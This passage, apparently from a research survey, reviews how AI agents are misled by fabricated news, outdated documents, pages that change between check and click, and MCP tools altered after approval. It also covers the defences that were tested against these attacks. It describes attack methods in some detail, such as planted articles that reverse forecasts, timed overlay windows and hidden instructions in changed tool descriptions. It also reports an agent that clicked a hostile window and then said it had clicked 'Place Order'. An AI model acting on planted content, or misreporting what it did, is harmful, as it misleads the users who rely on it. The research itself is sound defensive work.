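An attacker could deliberately make outdated evidence look current. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) notes that a trivial edit, such as fixing a typo, can renew a page's "last updated" date. Someone promoting an old guideline could republish it with a minor correction, and a ranking that rewards recency would then rank it higher.

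Even an accurate date shows only when someone wrote a document, not whether it still applies. A document can stay correct for decades or become obsolete within a week. Ahmed and colleagues isolated this problem with 50 cases in which official sources clearly stated when the old position ended. Each model saw the same old statement twice, once with an evaluation date before the change and once with a date after it. The correct response was the old answer for the earlier date and the new answer for the later one.

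| What the prompt contained | Qwen 72B switched correctly | Llama 70B switched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Dates only | 6 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| Dates and a sentence stating when the old position stopped applying | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Dates and a small table with the same information | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

Smaller models improved much less. The large models' poor results with dates alone are less damning than they look, because a person who hadn't heard of a rule change couldn't infer it from two dates either. With the end date in the prompt, the models only have to compare two dates, and the large ones could evidently reason about validity once they had that information.

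An old document rarely shows whether it has been replaced, because its writers couldn't know when that would happen. An agent has to find this out elsewhere, for example from a legal database that records repeals, a software project's list of retired functions, or a medical body's notice of withdrawal. Before relying on a document for an important decision, an agent could run a separate search for anything that replaces it. This would work best in fields that keep such records, so an attacker would do better to look for old documents in fields that don't.

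## Can an attacker supply false news that the agent cannot check?

An attacker who invents a news story can choose any event, including one dated after the model's knowledge cutoff, whereas someone who promotes an old document can use only positions that a real institution once held.

Models can often reject false claims about events covered in their training data, such as a web page stating that Germany, rather than Argentina, won the 2022 World Cup. That data can't help a model check a report that a regulator fined Disney yesterday. The model can judge whether the story is plausible, but a competent forger will make it plausible. It can also search for other reports, but a true story may also have only one source soon after the event.

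Zhang and Stadie measured how well models make this judgement. They showed four models 975 news passages one at a time, gave the date, and asked whether each passage was fabricated. One fifth of the passages were fabricated. The models flagged 98 percent of these (92 to 100 percent, depending on the model), but also 46 percent of the genuine passages (20 to 68 percent). Because genuine passages were four times as common, about two thirds of the passages the models flagged were real news.

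The models could detect some difference between forged and genuine passages. When told that exactly one of five passages was forged, they identified it 94 percent of the time, but a system in ordinary use doesn't get that information.

### What one article does to a forecast

In their main experiment, Zhang and Stadie attacked forecasting systems, which search the news and then predict a price or an event. They used 183 questions about stock returns and 308 yes/no questions about sports, politics and economic data, mostly from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. For each question, they fixed the direction in which to push the forecast and had a language model write one article about an invented event that supported that direction. The stock articles contained no price figures or forecasts, so the system had to draw its own conclusion.

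They first placed the article at the top of the five passages that a model read before forecasting. Their main measure is the reversal rate:

P(new forecast is on the attacker's side | original forecast was on the other side)

The rate was 82 percent for stocks and 74 percent for the other questions. Questions about politics (88 percent) and economics (83 percent) were more vulnerable than those about sports (51 percent). All five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, had rates of at least 72 percent on both sets. Chance explains only a small part of these rates, since rerunning the stock forecasts without the article reversed 17 percent of them.

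In one case, a system predicted that Disney's shares would rise 1.4 percent over five days, partly because *Toy Story 5* had opened well. After its search returned an invented report of a $2.5 billion fine, it predicted a fall of 2.4 percent. The change would have been sensible if the fine had been real. The written reasoning relied on the invented event in 95 percent of the attacked forecasts by a simple system, and included doubts about whether the event had happened in only 6 percent.

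Any new document can change a forecast, so the researchers also put genuine articles in the same position. The genuine articles changed 22 percent of decisions about stocks, while the fabricated ones changed 64 percent. On the other questions, the figures were 17 and 52 percent. Adding a document therefore accounts for about a third of the effect, and the invented event accounts for the rest.

The stock articles first had to pass a screening test by moving another model's forecast in the intended direction, so the 82 percent applies only to forgeries that had already worked on one model. But an attacker could screen articles the same way. The articles for the other questions did not have to pass this test, and they still reversed 74 percent.

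In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) found the same weakness in small open models. On 500 questions, one article moved 56 percent of opposing forecasts to the attacker's side. In a version with five articles per question, attributing the articles to major news agencies rather than obscure websites made no difference.

### Wider searches find the forgery more often

An article can change a forecast only if the system finds it, so Zhang and Stadie also added each article to an archive of genuine news and let the systems search as usual. They compared a simple forecaster, which searches once, with two leading systems that they rebuilt from published descriptions. One, the AIA Forecaster from the investment firm Bridgewater, runs ten agents. The other, from the AI company xAI, makes eight separate forecasts with its Grok model. Both allow up to six searches per agent or forecast.

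| Questions | Simple forecaster: found article / reversed | AIA Forecaster: found article / reversed | Grok system: found article / reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 17% / 33% | 88% / 33% | 90% / 41% |
| Sports | 23% / 16% | 88% / 22% | 85% / 26% |
| Politics | 33% / 31% | 98% / 63% | 97% / 74% |
| Economics | 28% / 30% | 89% / 46% | 83% / 57% |

Searching widely helps these systems forecast well, but it also gives them many more chances to find a single planted article. On stocks, the planted article caused most of the AIA Forecaster's reversals, while most of the simple forecaster's reversals were chance changes in runs that never found the article. The two systems' apparently equal vulnerability on stocks is therefore misleading.

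Reading more passages dilutes a forgery. Each AIA agent reads about 22 instead of five. When the agents were guaranteed to see the forged article, the system reversed 54 percent of opposing stock forecasts, compared with 80 percent for simple forecasters using the same models. With Grok 4.20 as the underlying model, dilution hardly helped, and both large systems reversed more than 90 percent.

The AIA Forecaster also has a supervisor, another model call that reviews the ten agents' forecasts. In 29 percent of attacked runs, the supervisor's output flagged that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor's forecast replaces the agents' average only when its confidence is high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. When the system ran its own searches, the supervisor's forecast replaced the average in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those changes moved the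 forecast towards the false story.

The 90 percent figure may not hold on the open web. The archives contained only about 3,000 to 4,500 passages each, and the researchers did not test live search because it would have required publishing false financial news. However, Lu and Zhang used an archive of 17.4 million articles, and their system still retrieved the planted ones in 84 percent of cases. Apparently, a system can still find an article that closely matches the question in a large archive.

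An attacker can also get a false story published. Zhang and Stadie point out that anyone can pay to distribute a press release. They cite a fake announcement in 2021 of a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Litecoin's price rose about 30 percent before Walmart denied the story.

### Why average accuracy hides the harm

The attack barely changed how often the forecasts were right overall. The simple systems predicted a stock's direction correctly 48 percent of the time without the articles and 52 percent with them, a difference that chance could explain. But these averages combine two large, opposite changes. Accuracy fell from 50 to 15 percent when the attacker's direction turned out to be wrong, and rose from 46 to 86 percent when it turned out to be right.

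If q is the share of questions on which the attacker's direction is right, the forecaster's accuracy is roughly

0.86 × q + 0.15 × (1 − q)

The researchers chose directions without knowing the outcome and were right on 96 of the 183 questions (52 percent). A real attacker may know more. Someone who wants to sell shares they know to be overpriced would invent good news about them. This would bring q close to zero and reduce the forecaster's accuracy on those questions to about 15 percent. If this attacker targeted one question in fifty, the forecaster's overall accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point. Its owner would lose money on the trades the attacker had chosen, but the forecaster's overall record would still look normal.

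The effect is weaker for longer-term forecasts. In a separate test on 37 stocks, one article reversed 72 percent of opposing seven-day forecasts and 54 percent of opposing thirty-day forecasts. This does little to protect an agent that trades within minutes of reading the news.

### Filtering and splitting the evidence

Zhang and Stadie tested two published defences. Filtering removes every passage that the model classifies as fabricated. Splitting divides the archive into eight parts, makes a separate forecast from each, and reports the median. Each article is in only one part, so it can influence only one of the eight forecasts.

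Each defence alone stopped attacks that used a single article. Filtering cut the reversal rate from 74 to 23 percent. Splitting, which let the article reach one forecast instead of all eight, cut it from 82 to 14 percent. Both reduced rates are close to what chance produces. However, attackers who adapted to one defence could get past it. Together, the defences stopped moderately larger attacks, but the largest attack tested still reversed 18 percent of opposing forecasts, about twice the 9 percent that change by chance. That result comes from only 42 questions, and the difference in reversals could be due to chance. The evidence of damage is a little stronger for decisions of all kinds. The attack changed 17 percent of them, compared with 9 percent in a rerun without the attack.

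The defences also have drawbacks on days when nobody attacks. Together they changed 29 percent of decisions, while rerunning the undefended system changed 9 percent. They discarded 39 percent of the genuine news. With them, the system declined to predict a meaningful price move 76 percent of the time instead of 62 percent, and needed 48 model calls per forecast. Neither defence made forecasts measurably less accurate, but accuracy over such short periods is too noisy to reveal a small loss.

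Filtering is especially likely to remove genuine recent news. Used alone, it removed 47 percent of the fresh genuine articles in a control test. An agent that discards whatever it can't verify goes back to relying on its old beliefs, like the chatbots that denied Nicolás Maduro's capture. Making an agent more suspicious therefore protects it from false news but leaves it more exposed to attackers who profit from stale beliefs.

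Splitting requires control of the archive. A company can divide up its own collection of news, but an agent that searches the open web can't do the same. The systems that found the forgeries most often therefore can't use the stronger pair of defences.

Lu and Zhang tested a list of approved publishers, which blocked all articles from unknown sites without harming ordinary forecasts. The list works only if the system can verify who published an article, instead of trusting the name attached to it.

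### Trading on invented news

A wrong forecast costs money only when someone acts on it. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave trading agents $5,000 each and replayed a month of US share prices for about 100 companies. They left the prices unchanged but replaced news and social media posts with invented crises and breakthroughs. They tested an adaptive agent, which chose its own tools and actions, and a procedural agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps.

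| Agent and information | Return over the month | Average share of portfolio in its largest holding |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, no added news | 7.8% | 26% |
| Adaptive, genuine news | 11.6% | 43% |
| Adaptive, invented news | 5.3% | 41% |
| Procedural, invented news | 5.8% | 13% |

Genuine news helped the adaptive agent, which responded by making larger bets. It bet almost as much on invented news, and ended up worse off than if it had read no news. The size of its loss therefore depended both on whether it believed the news and on how strongly it acted on it.

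The procedural agent kept most of its money in cash and spread the rest widely. Yan and colleagues credit its steadier results to these limits rather than to an ability to recognize misinformation. They compare its results with the adaptive agent's run without false news, so it is hard to tell how much the false news cost the procedural agent. The experiment also covers only one month and excludes trading fees, so the returns are better evidence of how the agents behaved than of how much a real attack would cost.

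Dividing the work among several agents may limit the damage. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted persistently negative posts about Apple in a simulated month of trading. The posts reduced a single agent's return by 5 to 6 percentage points. They reduced the return of a system in which separate analysts reported to two coordinators by at most 2.4 points, partly because the analysts who read company accounts and news did not see the posts. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model than current ones, and traded only one stock.

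### When little reliable text exists

A false story has less competition on a topic that reliable sources have hardly covered, which researchers call a data void. Abundant coverage can crowd out a forgery. On Zhang and Stadie's questions about whether a price would be above a certain level, searches found the fabricated article in only 5 percent of cases because the archive contained many genuine price reports. When the model did read the article, it reversed 88 percent of the forecasts that had contradicted the article.

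Some data voids last for years because few people care about the topic. Others open with a news event and close as reporters publish accurate accounts. NewsGuard (2025), a company that tracks misinformation, found in its June 2025 tests that false claims about fast-moving events, such as the war between Israel and Iran, reached chatbots before accurate reporting was available. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news more than 28 percent of the time, although that round of testing used only ten claims.

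On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video was linked to Russia, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its falsehoods.

Invented events are also hard to check because reliable outlets rarely report that something did not happen. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by GDI, an organization that studies online disinformation, gives the example of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russian state media falsely claimed Russia had captured. No mainstream coverage contradicted the claim. GDI asked a model from the French company Mistral about the village eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as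 fact.

An agent might wait for a second, independent report, but silence is informative only if a true story would have attracted more coverage. Suppose a story with one source is initially as likely to be true as false, and independent outlets would never confirm a false one. Let c be the probability that a second outlet would have reported a true story by now. If none has, the probability that the story is true is

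(1 − c) / (2 − c)

Business reporters would quickly pick up a $2.5 billion fine against Disney. Suppose the agent starts out thinking the story is 50 percent likely to be true. If a true story had a 99 percent chance of appearing in a second source within an hour, an hour of silence reduces that probability to 1 percent. For the capture of a small village, the chance of a second report might be only 30 percent, and the same silence leaves the probability at 41 percent. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a rule requiring two sources works well for major companies and poorly in a data void. Waiting for a second source also lengthens the agent's exposure window if the story is true.

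Cautious wording can make an agent more likely to reject a true story, and early reports of real events are often full of qualifications. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* that agents wrongly rejected 14.5 percent of true claims in cautious wording, compared with 6.8 percent in confident wording. Cautious wording did not make false claims easier to detect. The five models they tested date from 2024, so newer ones may handle uncertainty better.

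### Did someone plant the propaganda for chatbots?

Researchers disagree about why chatbots sometimes repeat Russian propaganda. Some think someone published it for chatbots to find, a tactic known as LLM grooming. Others think the chatbots repeat it because they found no better sources.

The dispute began with a NewsGuard report in March 2025 about the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) explains that the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators and produce no original reporting. NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of answers. A month earlier, the American Sunlight Project had warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than human readers.

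Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They entered each of 13 prompts into four chatbots, four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent of the answers supported a false claim. Eight percent cited a Pravda site, and most of those described the claim as unverified or disputed.

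Alyukov and colleagues mainly argue that if the Pravda network had successfully groomed the models, its sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. But of the 34 answers that cited it, 14 came from NewsGuard's very specific prompts and 20 from prompts based on obscure stories that only Pravda sites had carried. The researchers also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, and for counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

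This is good evidence that publishing large amounts of propaganda did little to change answers on well-covered topics. It is weaker evidence against deliberate planting, because a planted story would also work best where no other sources cover the subject. The researchers acknowledge that a campaign could target these data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, since it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the subject. But bulk republishing will still fill many voids unintentionally. The study was also small, ran on a single day, and included only three prompts about widely debunked claims.

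Part of the disagreement comes from confusing why someone published a false story with why a chatbot relied on it. A data void can explain the chatbot's reliance whatever the publisher's motive was. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) combines the two explanations by describing grooming as an attempt to influence chatbots by targeting data voids.

Later audits found very different rates, largely because their questions differ. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a single Russian propaganda organization, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). About one in six answers supported the claims, and 52 percent rebutted them. GDI chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage, and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70 percent of answers, including those that added a warning. Claude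 presented such a claim as true in about 20 percent of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34 percent.

The results of the largest of these audits don't fit either explanation well. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre, examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6 percent of the time, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. Only 1 percent of these citations were to the Pravda network, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The citations did not increase before the election, which counts against a coordinated campaign. They were also most common on well-documented topics, so a shortage of reliable text can't be the main cause. The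 researchers mostly blame how assistants select sources in each language. The answers were generally factual, but they seldom told readers that a source had ties to a state.

Blocking known propaganda sites should work if those sites are the main problem. GDI tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed between the two conditions, at 10 and 13. The same claims had probably spread to sites not on the list, though the sample is too small to rule out a benefit from blocking.

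## What can change while an agent reasons or waits for a tool?

An agent that has just read an accurate page can still act on outdated information, because the page may change while the agent decides what to do. This gap usually lasts only seconds, but whoever runs the page can time a change to fall within it.

### A file that changes after the check

Programmers have studied time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaws for decades. In the classic case, a program that can write to every file on a shared computer saves files for users who don't have that access.

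1. A user asks the program to save some text in a file named "report".
2. The program checks whether the user has permission to change "report". The user owns the file, so the answer is yes.
3. Before the program goes any further, the user replaces "report" with a link to the file that stores everyone's passwords.
4. The program opens "report", follows the link and overwrites the password file.

The program checked a file name, and the name then referred to a different file. Programmers can prevent this by having the program open the file first and then check the file it opened. They can also use a single operation that checks and opens the file, which leaves no time for a swap.

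*Atomicity for Agents*, by Linxi Jiang and three colleagues at Ohio State University, applies the same idea to agents that use a web browser. Let Bind(a, s) be the thing that action a refers to when the page is in state s, such as a particular button or price. The flaw occurs when

s(check) ≠ s(use) and Bind(a, s(check)) ≠ Bind(a, s(use))

A page can change after an agent looks at it, and the change can make the agent's planned action apply to something else. Suppose an agent decides to click the spot where it saw a "Continue reading" button. If an advertisement loads on top of the button, the click opens the advertisement. If only a photo further down the page changes, the click still does what the agent intended.

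The attacker in this study controls only a web page that the agent visits. The agent's software, model and instructions stay intact, and the page must keep working normally for human visitors.

### Ten browser agents on changing pages

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites.

| What changes | Built pages | Real websites |
|---|---|---|
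| Layout | A pop-up covers a link; a carousel moves on to another advertisement; a late advertisement pushes a product down | Carousels on eBay and Amazon |
| Data | A ticket price or an auction bid passes the buyer's limit; a share price falls after rising; an item sells out | Prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap; other people's edits in Google Sheets |
| Expiring states | A one-time password or a CAPTCHA (a test to keep out bots) runs out | None |

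In the ticket case, the user tells the agent to buy if the price is at most $600. The page shows $500 when the agent looks and $700 by the time it clicks.

Seven of the ten agents failed all 14 cases. The other three passed the five layout cases but failed the remaining nine. The results differed because the seven click on screen coordinates, so they hit whatever is at that position when the click arrives. The other three act on a specific page element, such as a link, so the action follows the element if it moves and usually fails harmlessly if it disappears. Midscene, one of the seven, also reads the page's structure, but it still failed the layout cases because it clicks on coordinates.

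Referring to the right element doesn't protect an agent if the element's meaning changes. For example, a "Buy" button can stay the same while the price goes from $500 to $700.

These results show that the flaw is common, but they don't measure how often it would cause trouble in ordinary use, because the researchers made the changes on the pages they built happen while the agents were planning. The ticket site they built is harsher than many real shops, because it doesn't show the new price on the page after the click. Those shops show a total before payment, which gives the agent a second chance to notice. The two price sites were a milder test, because the agent only had to report a price. That price changes every few seconds, so an agent that needs several seconds to answer will often give an outdated price even without an attack.

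The expiring cases fit Su and colleagues' definition of a stale action, which is one that would have worked on the screen the agent saw but no longer works. They don't fit the formula well, because the password box is the same before and after the password expires. Instead of buying the wrong thing, the agent may request one code after another and never log in.

A dishonest shop could use the ticket trick with little risk. It would show a low price for a few seconds after the page loads and then raise it. A person still reading would see the new price, and the shop could say its prices change all the time, as many shops' prices do.

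### Attacks on desktop agents

Agents that operate a whole desktop through screenshots have the same weakness, but exploiting it requires more access. The attacker in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* already runs a program on the agent's computer, perhaps through a malicious browser extension, and could probably do other damage.

One attack uses a hidden window placed over the spot where a "Place Order" button appears. The attacker makes the window visible one second after the agent takes its screenshot. In one version, the window displayed a prompt to confirm a $9,999 transfer. Claude Opus 4.6 clicked on the attacker's window in all 45 trials and reported that it had clicked "Place Order".

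The attack worked on GPT-4o in 58 percent of trials and on Qwen3.6-plus in none. When it failed, it was only because these models aimed slightly lower and missed the window. An attacker who knew where each model tends to click could move the window there. A second attack, which put an invisible layer over the web page to catch the click, worked on all three models in at least 91 percent of trials.

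### Checking again just before acting

The natural defence is pre-execution validation, which means checking immediately before an action that what it depends on hasn't changed. Jiang and colleagues built a version for browsers:

1. When the agent reads the page, the software attaches two monitors that browsers already provide. One records changes to the page's elements and text, and the other records changes in the size of visible elements.
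2. The monitors keep running while the agent plans.
3. Just before the agent acts, the software looks at the records. If they are empty, the action goes ahead.
4. If they contain any change, the software cancels the action and alerts the user.

They added this to one of the seven agents that had failed every case, a sample application from OpenAI, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent failed in every case without the defence and took no wrong actions with it. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. They also tried adding a warning about page updates to the agent's instructions, which made no difference. The warning couldn't help much because the agent still chose its action from the old page and couldn't see the new one before acting.

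The check and the action are still separate steps, so a short gap remains, which the researchers measured at about 0.13 seconds. This leaves the attacker a window about 77 times shorter than the planning time, which they assumed to be around 10 seconds. The window is also harder to hit, because planning time varies and the attacker can't see when the agent will finish.

A simple model gives the attacker's best chance. If planning takes between a and b seconds, with every time equally likely, and the remaining gap lasts w seconds, a single well-timed change succeeds with a probability of at most

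w / (b − a)

With planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, the predicted success rate is 0.13/5, or 2.6 percent. In real tests, the attack succeeded twice in 1,000 attempts with the change at a fixed moment and three times in 1,000 attempts with the change at random moments. These rates are about a tenth of the predicted rate, perhaps because real planning times vary more widely than the assumed range. An attacker whose page receives thousands of agents would still succeed against a few of them, but many of the failed attempts would set off an alert.

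Such a check detects only the changes it monitors. The desktop study tested a similar defence that compares the area around the click, the whole screen and the list of open windows with their earlier state. It stopped all 180 attacks that used visible windows, with no false alarms, but almost none of those using the invisible layer, because the screen looked the same before and after. A monitor that reads the page's structure is more likely to catch an invisible layer. However, the browser version ignores some style changes to avoid needless alarms, and an attacker could look for a harmful change among those.

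### A page that never stops changing

The drop from 100 percent to zero is limited evidence for the defence, because the test counted only wrong actions and the page changed in all 14 cases. A defence that blocked every action would also have scored zero. Blocking also doesn't always give users what they wanted. Someone who asked the agent to open advertisement A gets an alert instead, and a one-time password still expires.

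Many ordinary pages change constantly as they load new advertisements or refresh a counter. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that such changes can cause unnecessary alerts but don't measure how many. A rough calculation suggests that there could be a lot. If changes that the monitors record arrive at random, on average every m seconds, the chance that none arrives during T seconds of planning is

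e^(−T/m)

If an agent plans for 10 seconds before clicking, the chance that the page is still unchanged is 37 percent if the page changes every 10 seconds on average, and 14 percent if it changes every 5. In the second case, the agent would need about seven attempts for each successful click.

A hostile page could exploit this defence by changing something every second. A company that doesn't want agents to cancel their users' subscriptions could put a ticking clock on the cancellation page, and an agent using it would never press the button. The researchers list stopping a task among an attacker's possible goals, but none of their 14 cases tests the defence against a page that keeps changing. Users who get repeated alerts may also turn the check off.

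### Which changes should stop an action?

A better check would stop the agent only when a change matters. Zheng, Long and colleagues measured how much such a check helps in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026). Their agents manage computer systems using 16 kinds of operation, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or giving someone access.

In one example, an agent wants to release a dataset after reading that it has passed its tests. The record is at version 17. An auditor then adds a note that doesn't affect the release but moves the record to version 18. In the paired example, the dataset fails a new test, which also moves the record to version 18, and the release is no longer safe. The researchers compared three checks that the database runs as part of the write.

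| The database refuses the action if | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Harmful changes that got through |
|---|---|---|
| anything in the system has changed | 100% | 0% |
| the record has a new version number | 80% | 0% |
| the conditions for a safe action no longer hold | 0% | 0% |

The browser defence resembles the first row, though it leaves out some cosmetic changes. The 80 percent in the second row depends on the test's mix of cases, because a fifth of the harmless changes didn't touch the version number.

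When the software checked the record and then wrote to it in a separate step, changes made between the two steps caused as many unsafe writes as having no check. A separate check therefore helps an agent only by shortening the gap. There were no unsafe writes when the surrounding software kept the version number. When the database instead relied on the number the model had written in its request, 4.9 percent of decisions led to unsafe writes, because the small models in the test sometimes wrote a different number that happened to match the new version.

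The third check is seriously limited because someone has to list the right conditions in advance. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that their conditions didn't cover, and all five got through. An adversary would look for such an omission. Checking for any change leaves fewer omissions to exploit, but it interrupts far more legitimate work.

Web pages don't currently let an agent attach a condition to a click. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could let an agent submit a click with a description of the button and its surroundings, and refuse the click if either had changed. They also suggest briefly freezing the part of the page that the agent is about to use. Neither measure would stop a shop from displaying one price and charging another, because the browser can't see what happens on the shop's computers.

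### Gaps between one tool and the next

Changes can also happen between two of an agent's steps. An agent might find a free hour on a calendar, but by the time it has reasoned about the result and tries to book a meeting, someone else may have taken the hour. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied this with 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. They judged by hand that 56 could involve a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw. They then tested three defences, mostly with GPT-4o, an older model.

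- Another model call rewrote the user's request to discourage separate checks and actions. This reduced the number of risky plans only from 55 to 53.
- A monitor looked for risky pairs of tools, using a list that GPT-4o had drawn up from the tools' descriptions. It caught 14 percent of the risky sequences in the agent's own plans.
- The third defence merged risky pairs into one tool, so that the model no longer reasoned between the check and the action. In the messaging tasks, this cut the gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

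With all three together, the share of completed runs that contained a flaw fell from 12 to 8 percent, and the average gap fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. The drop in flawed runs is weak evidence, since it amounts to about three tasks out of 66. The shorter gap is more convincing. But merging tools works only when the agent has no decision to make between the two steps, so an agent that compares five suppliers before paying one can't use a single tool for the whole job.

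The 8 percent and 0 percent figures do not show which defence is better, because this study measured whether a flaw was possible, while the browser study measured whether agents actually did the wrong thing. There are few other experiments to compare them with. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey from July, found only two papers on TOCTOU flaws in agents, although Zheng and colleagues cite several newer systems that check again before acting.

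### Tools that change after approval

The longest of these gaps begin when a user approves a tool. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a tool's operator describe to the agent what the tool does. The user or a security team reviews the description once, but the operator can change the tool afterward. Security researchers call this attack a rug pull.

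*ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a tool named "Daily Wallpaper" that at first only supplies pictures. After users approve it, its operator changes it to search their documents for financial terms and upload what it finds. Because the name and version number stay the same, the software that connects the agent to the tool doesn't ask for approval again. *MCP-38* (March 2026), a threat catalogue, reports that this software doesn't warn users when a tool's definition changes. According to *MCPThreatHive* (2026), the protocol also has no way to tie an approval to one version of a tool's description.

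The operator can choose when to make the change and wait until many people rely on the tool. A changed description may also contain hidden instructions to the model, which makes the attack a form of prompt injection.

A simple partial remedy is for the agent's software to store a fingerprint of the description (a short code calculated from its text) when the user approves it. The software could compare the fingerprint before each use and ask again if it differs. But many tools run on their operators' computers, and an operator can replace the code without changing the description. *MCP-38* lists this as a separate variant. A fingerprint of the description can't detect that change, so the agent's owner also has to limit which files and accounts the tool can reach. These sources show that the vulnerability exists, but they are poor evidence of how often attackers exploit it.

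### Faster answers or better ones?

The world has less time to change when an agent answers sooner, but faster answers are usually less accurate. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off in simulated share trading. The study used Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and sped them up by compression, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits. Each agent started with $10,000 and traded Nvidia and Amazon shares, using second-by-second prices from August 5, 2024. When an opportunity arose, the simulated exchange gave faster agents better prices.

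| Model size | Compression | Time per decision | Return for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | None (16 bits) | 1.30 seconds | 17.2% |
| 14 billion | 8 bits | 0.80 seconds | 23.1% |
| 14 billion | 8 bits, with a fifth of the layers at 4 | 0.71 seconds | 26.5% |
| 14 billion | 8 bits, with two fifths at 4 | 0.62 seconds | 12.9% |
| 14 billion | 8 bits, with three fifths at 4 | 0.56 seconds | 0.0% |
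| 7 billion | None (16 bits) | 0.62 seconds | −3.3% |
| 7 billion | 8 bits | 0.39 seconds | −12.9% |

The large model earned more as compression made it faster, up to a point. Further compression damaged its judgement and eventually made its output useless. The smaller model lost money at every speed. Two agents each took 0.62 seconds, but the one with the larger model earned 12.9 percent while the other lost 3.3 percent.

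The best balance depends on the task. In a fighting game, a model with only 3 billion parameters did best, taking about 0.2 seconds per move. The game accepts around five actions a second, so a faster model would have had no advantage.

The trading figures are weak evidence of real profits. The simulation's rules rewarded speed, and the test covered two stocks on a single day when stock markets fell sharply around the world. A real trader shouldn't expect a return of 26 percent in a day. Even the fastest of these agents would be thousands of times slower than the firms that compete for stale quotes on real exchanges. The finding that a fast bad decision can be worse than no decision seems more likely to hold elsewhere.

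The same choice applies to current models. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 models, including a new kind, such as Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API, that picks from a list of options and gives a probability for each without writing any text. The table compares their typical response times with those of some ordinary language models, with any reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

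| Model | Response time | Correct, all non-agent tasks | Correct, forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 seconds | 81.1% | 61.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2 seconds | 80.1% | 57.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.3 seconds | 71.2% | 49.2% |
| Jev | 0.32 seconds | 72.6% | 44.1% |
| OpenAI Decisions API | 0.14 seconds | 68.6% | 48.3% |

Jev is four times as fast as GPT-6 Luna and slightly more accurate overall, so greater speed doesn't always mean lower accuracy. But the fast models do worst on forecasting, which is what a trading agent needs most. Chen and colleagues caution against using these models to forecast in trading without careful design and testing.

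*System1-Arena* also has a real-time mode for video games, driving and a drone. Each time the model makes a decision, the simulation advances by that model's usual response time and the previous action continues. A car keeps accelerating, for example, while the model decides whether to brake. The published scores for individual real-time tasks cover only Jev. It got through a roundabout in 7 of 10 attempts and an intersection in 3 of 10, but failed every attempt at merging into traffic and lost all ten games of Pong by 21 to 0. Without scores for slower models, or for Jev in a simulation that pauses while it decides, we can't tell how much delay and poor decisions each contributed to these failures.

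Other researchers try to avoid a fixed compromise between speed and careful thought. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) runs a quick and a slow line of reasoning side by side. The combination beat either one alone, and its advantage was larger when time was shorter. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) moves the slow thinking to the pauses between attempts at a game. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) trains agents in games that keep running while they think, so that they learn to think longer only when a delay does little harm. Adversaries may be able to exploit this in a new way by making a situation look urgent, for instance with a false countdown, so that the agent thinks less than it should.

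### How far a price moves while an agent thinks

For a trading agent, the cost of delay can be estimated from how much prices usually move. Suppose a share has an annual volatility of 30 percent, meaning that its price changes over a year have a standard deviation of 30 percent. US exchanges are open for 6.5 hours on about 252 days a year, which comes to 5,896,800 seconds. Under the square-root rule for independent price moves,

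standard deviation over one second = 30% / √5,896,800 ≈ 1.24 basis points

average move in one second ≈ 0.8 × 1.24 ≈ 1 basis point

average move in four minutes ≈ 1 × √240 ≈ 15 basis points

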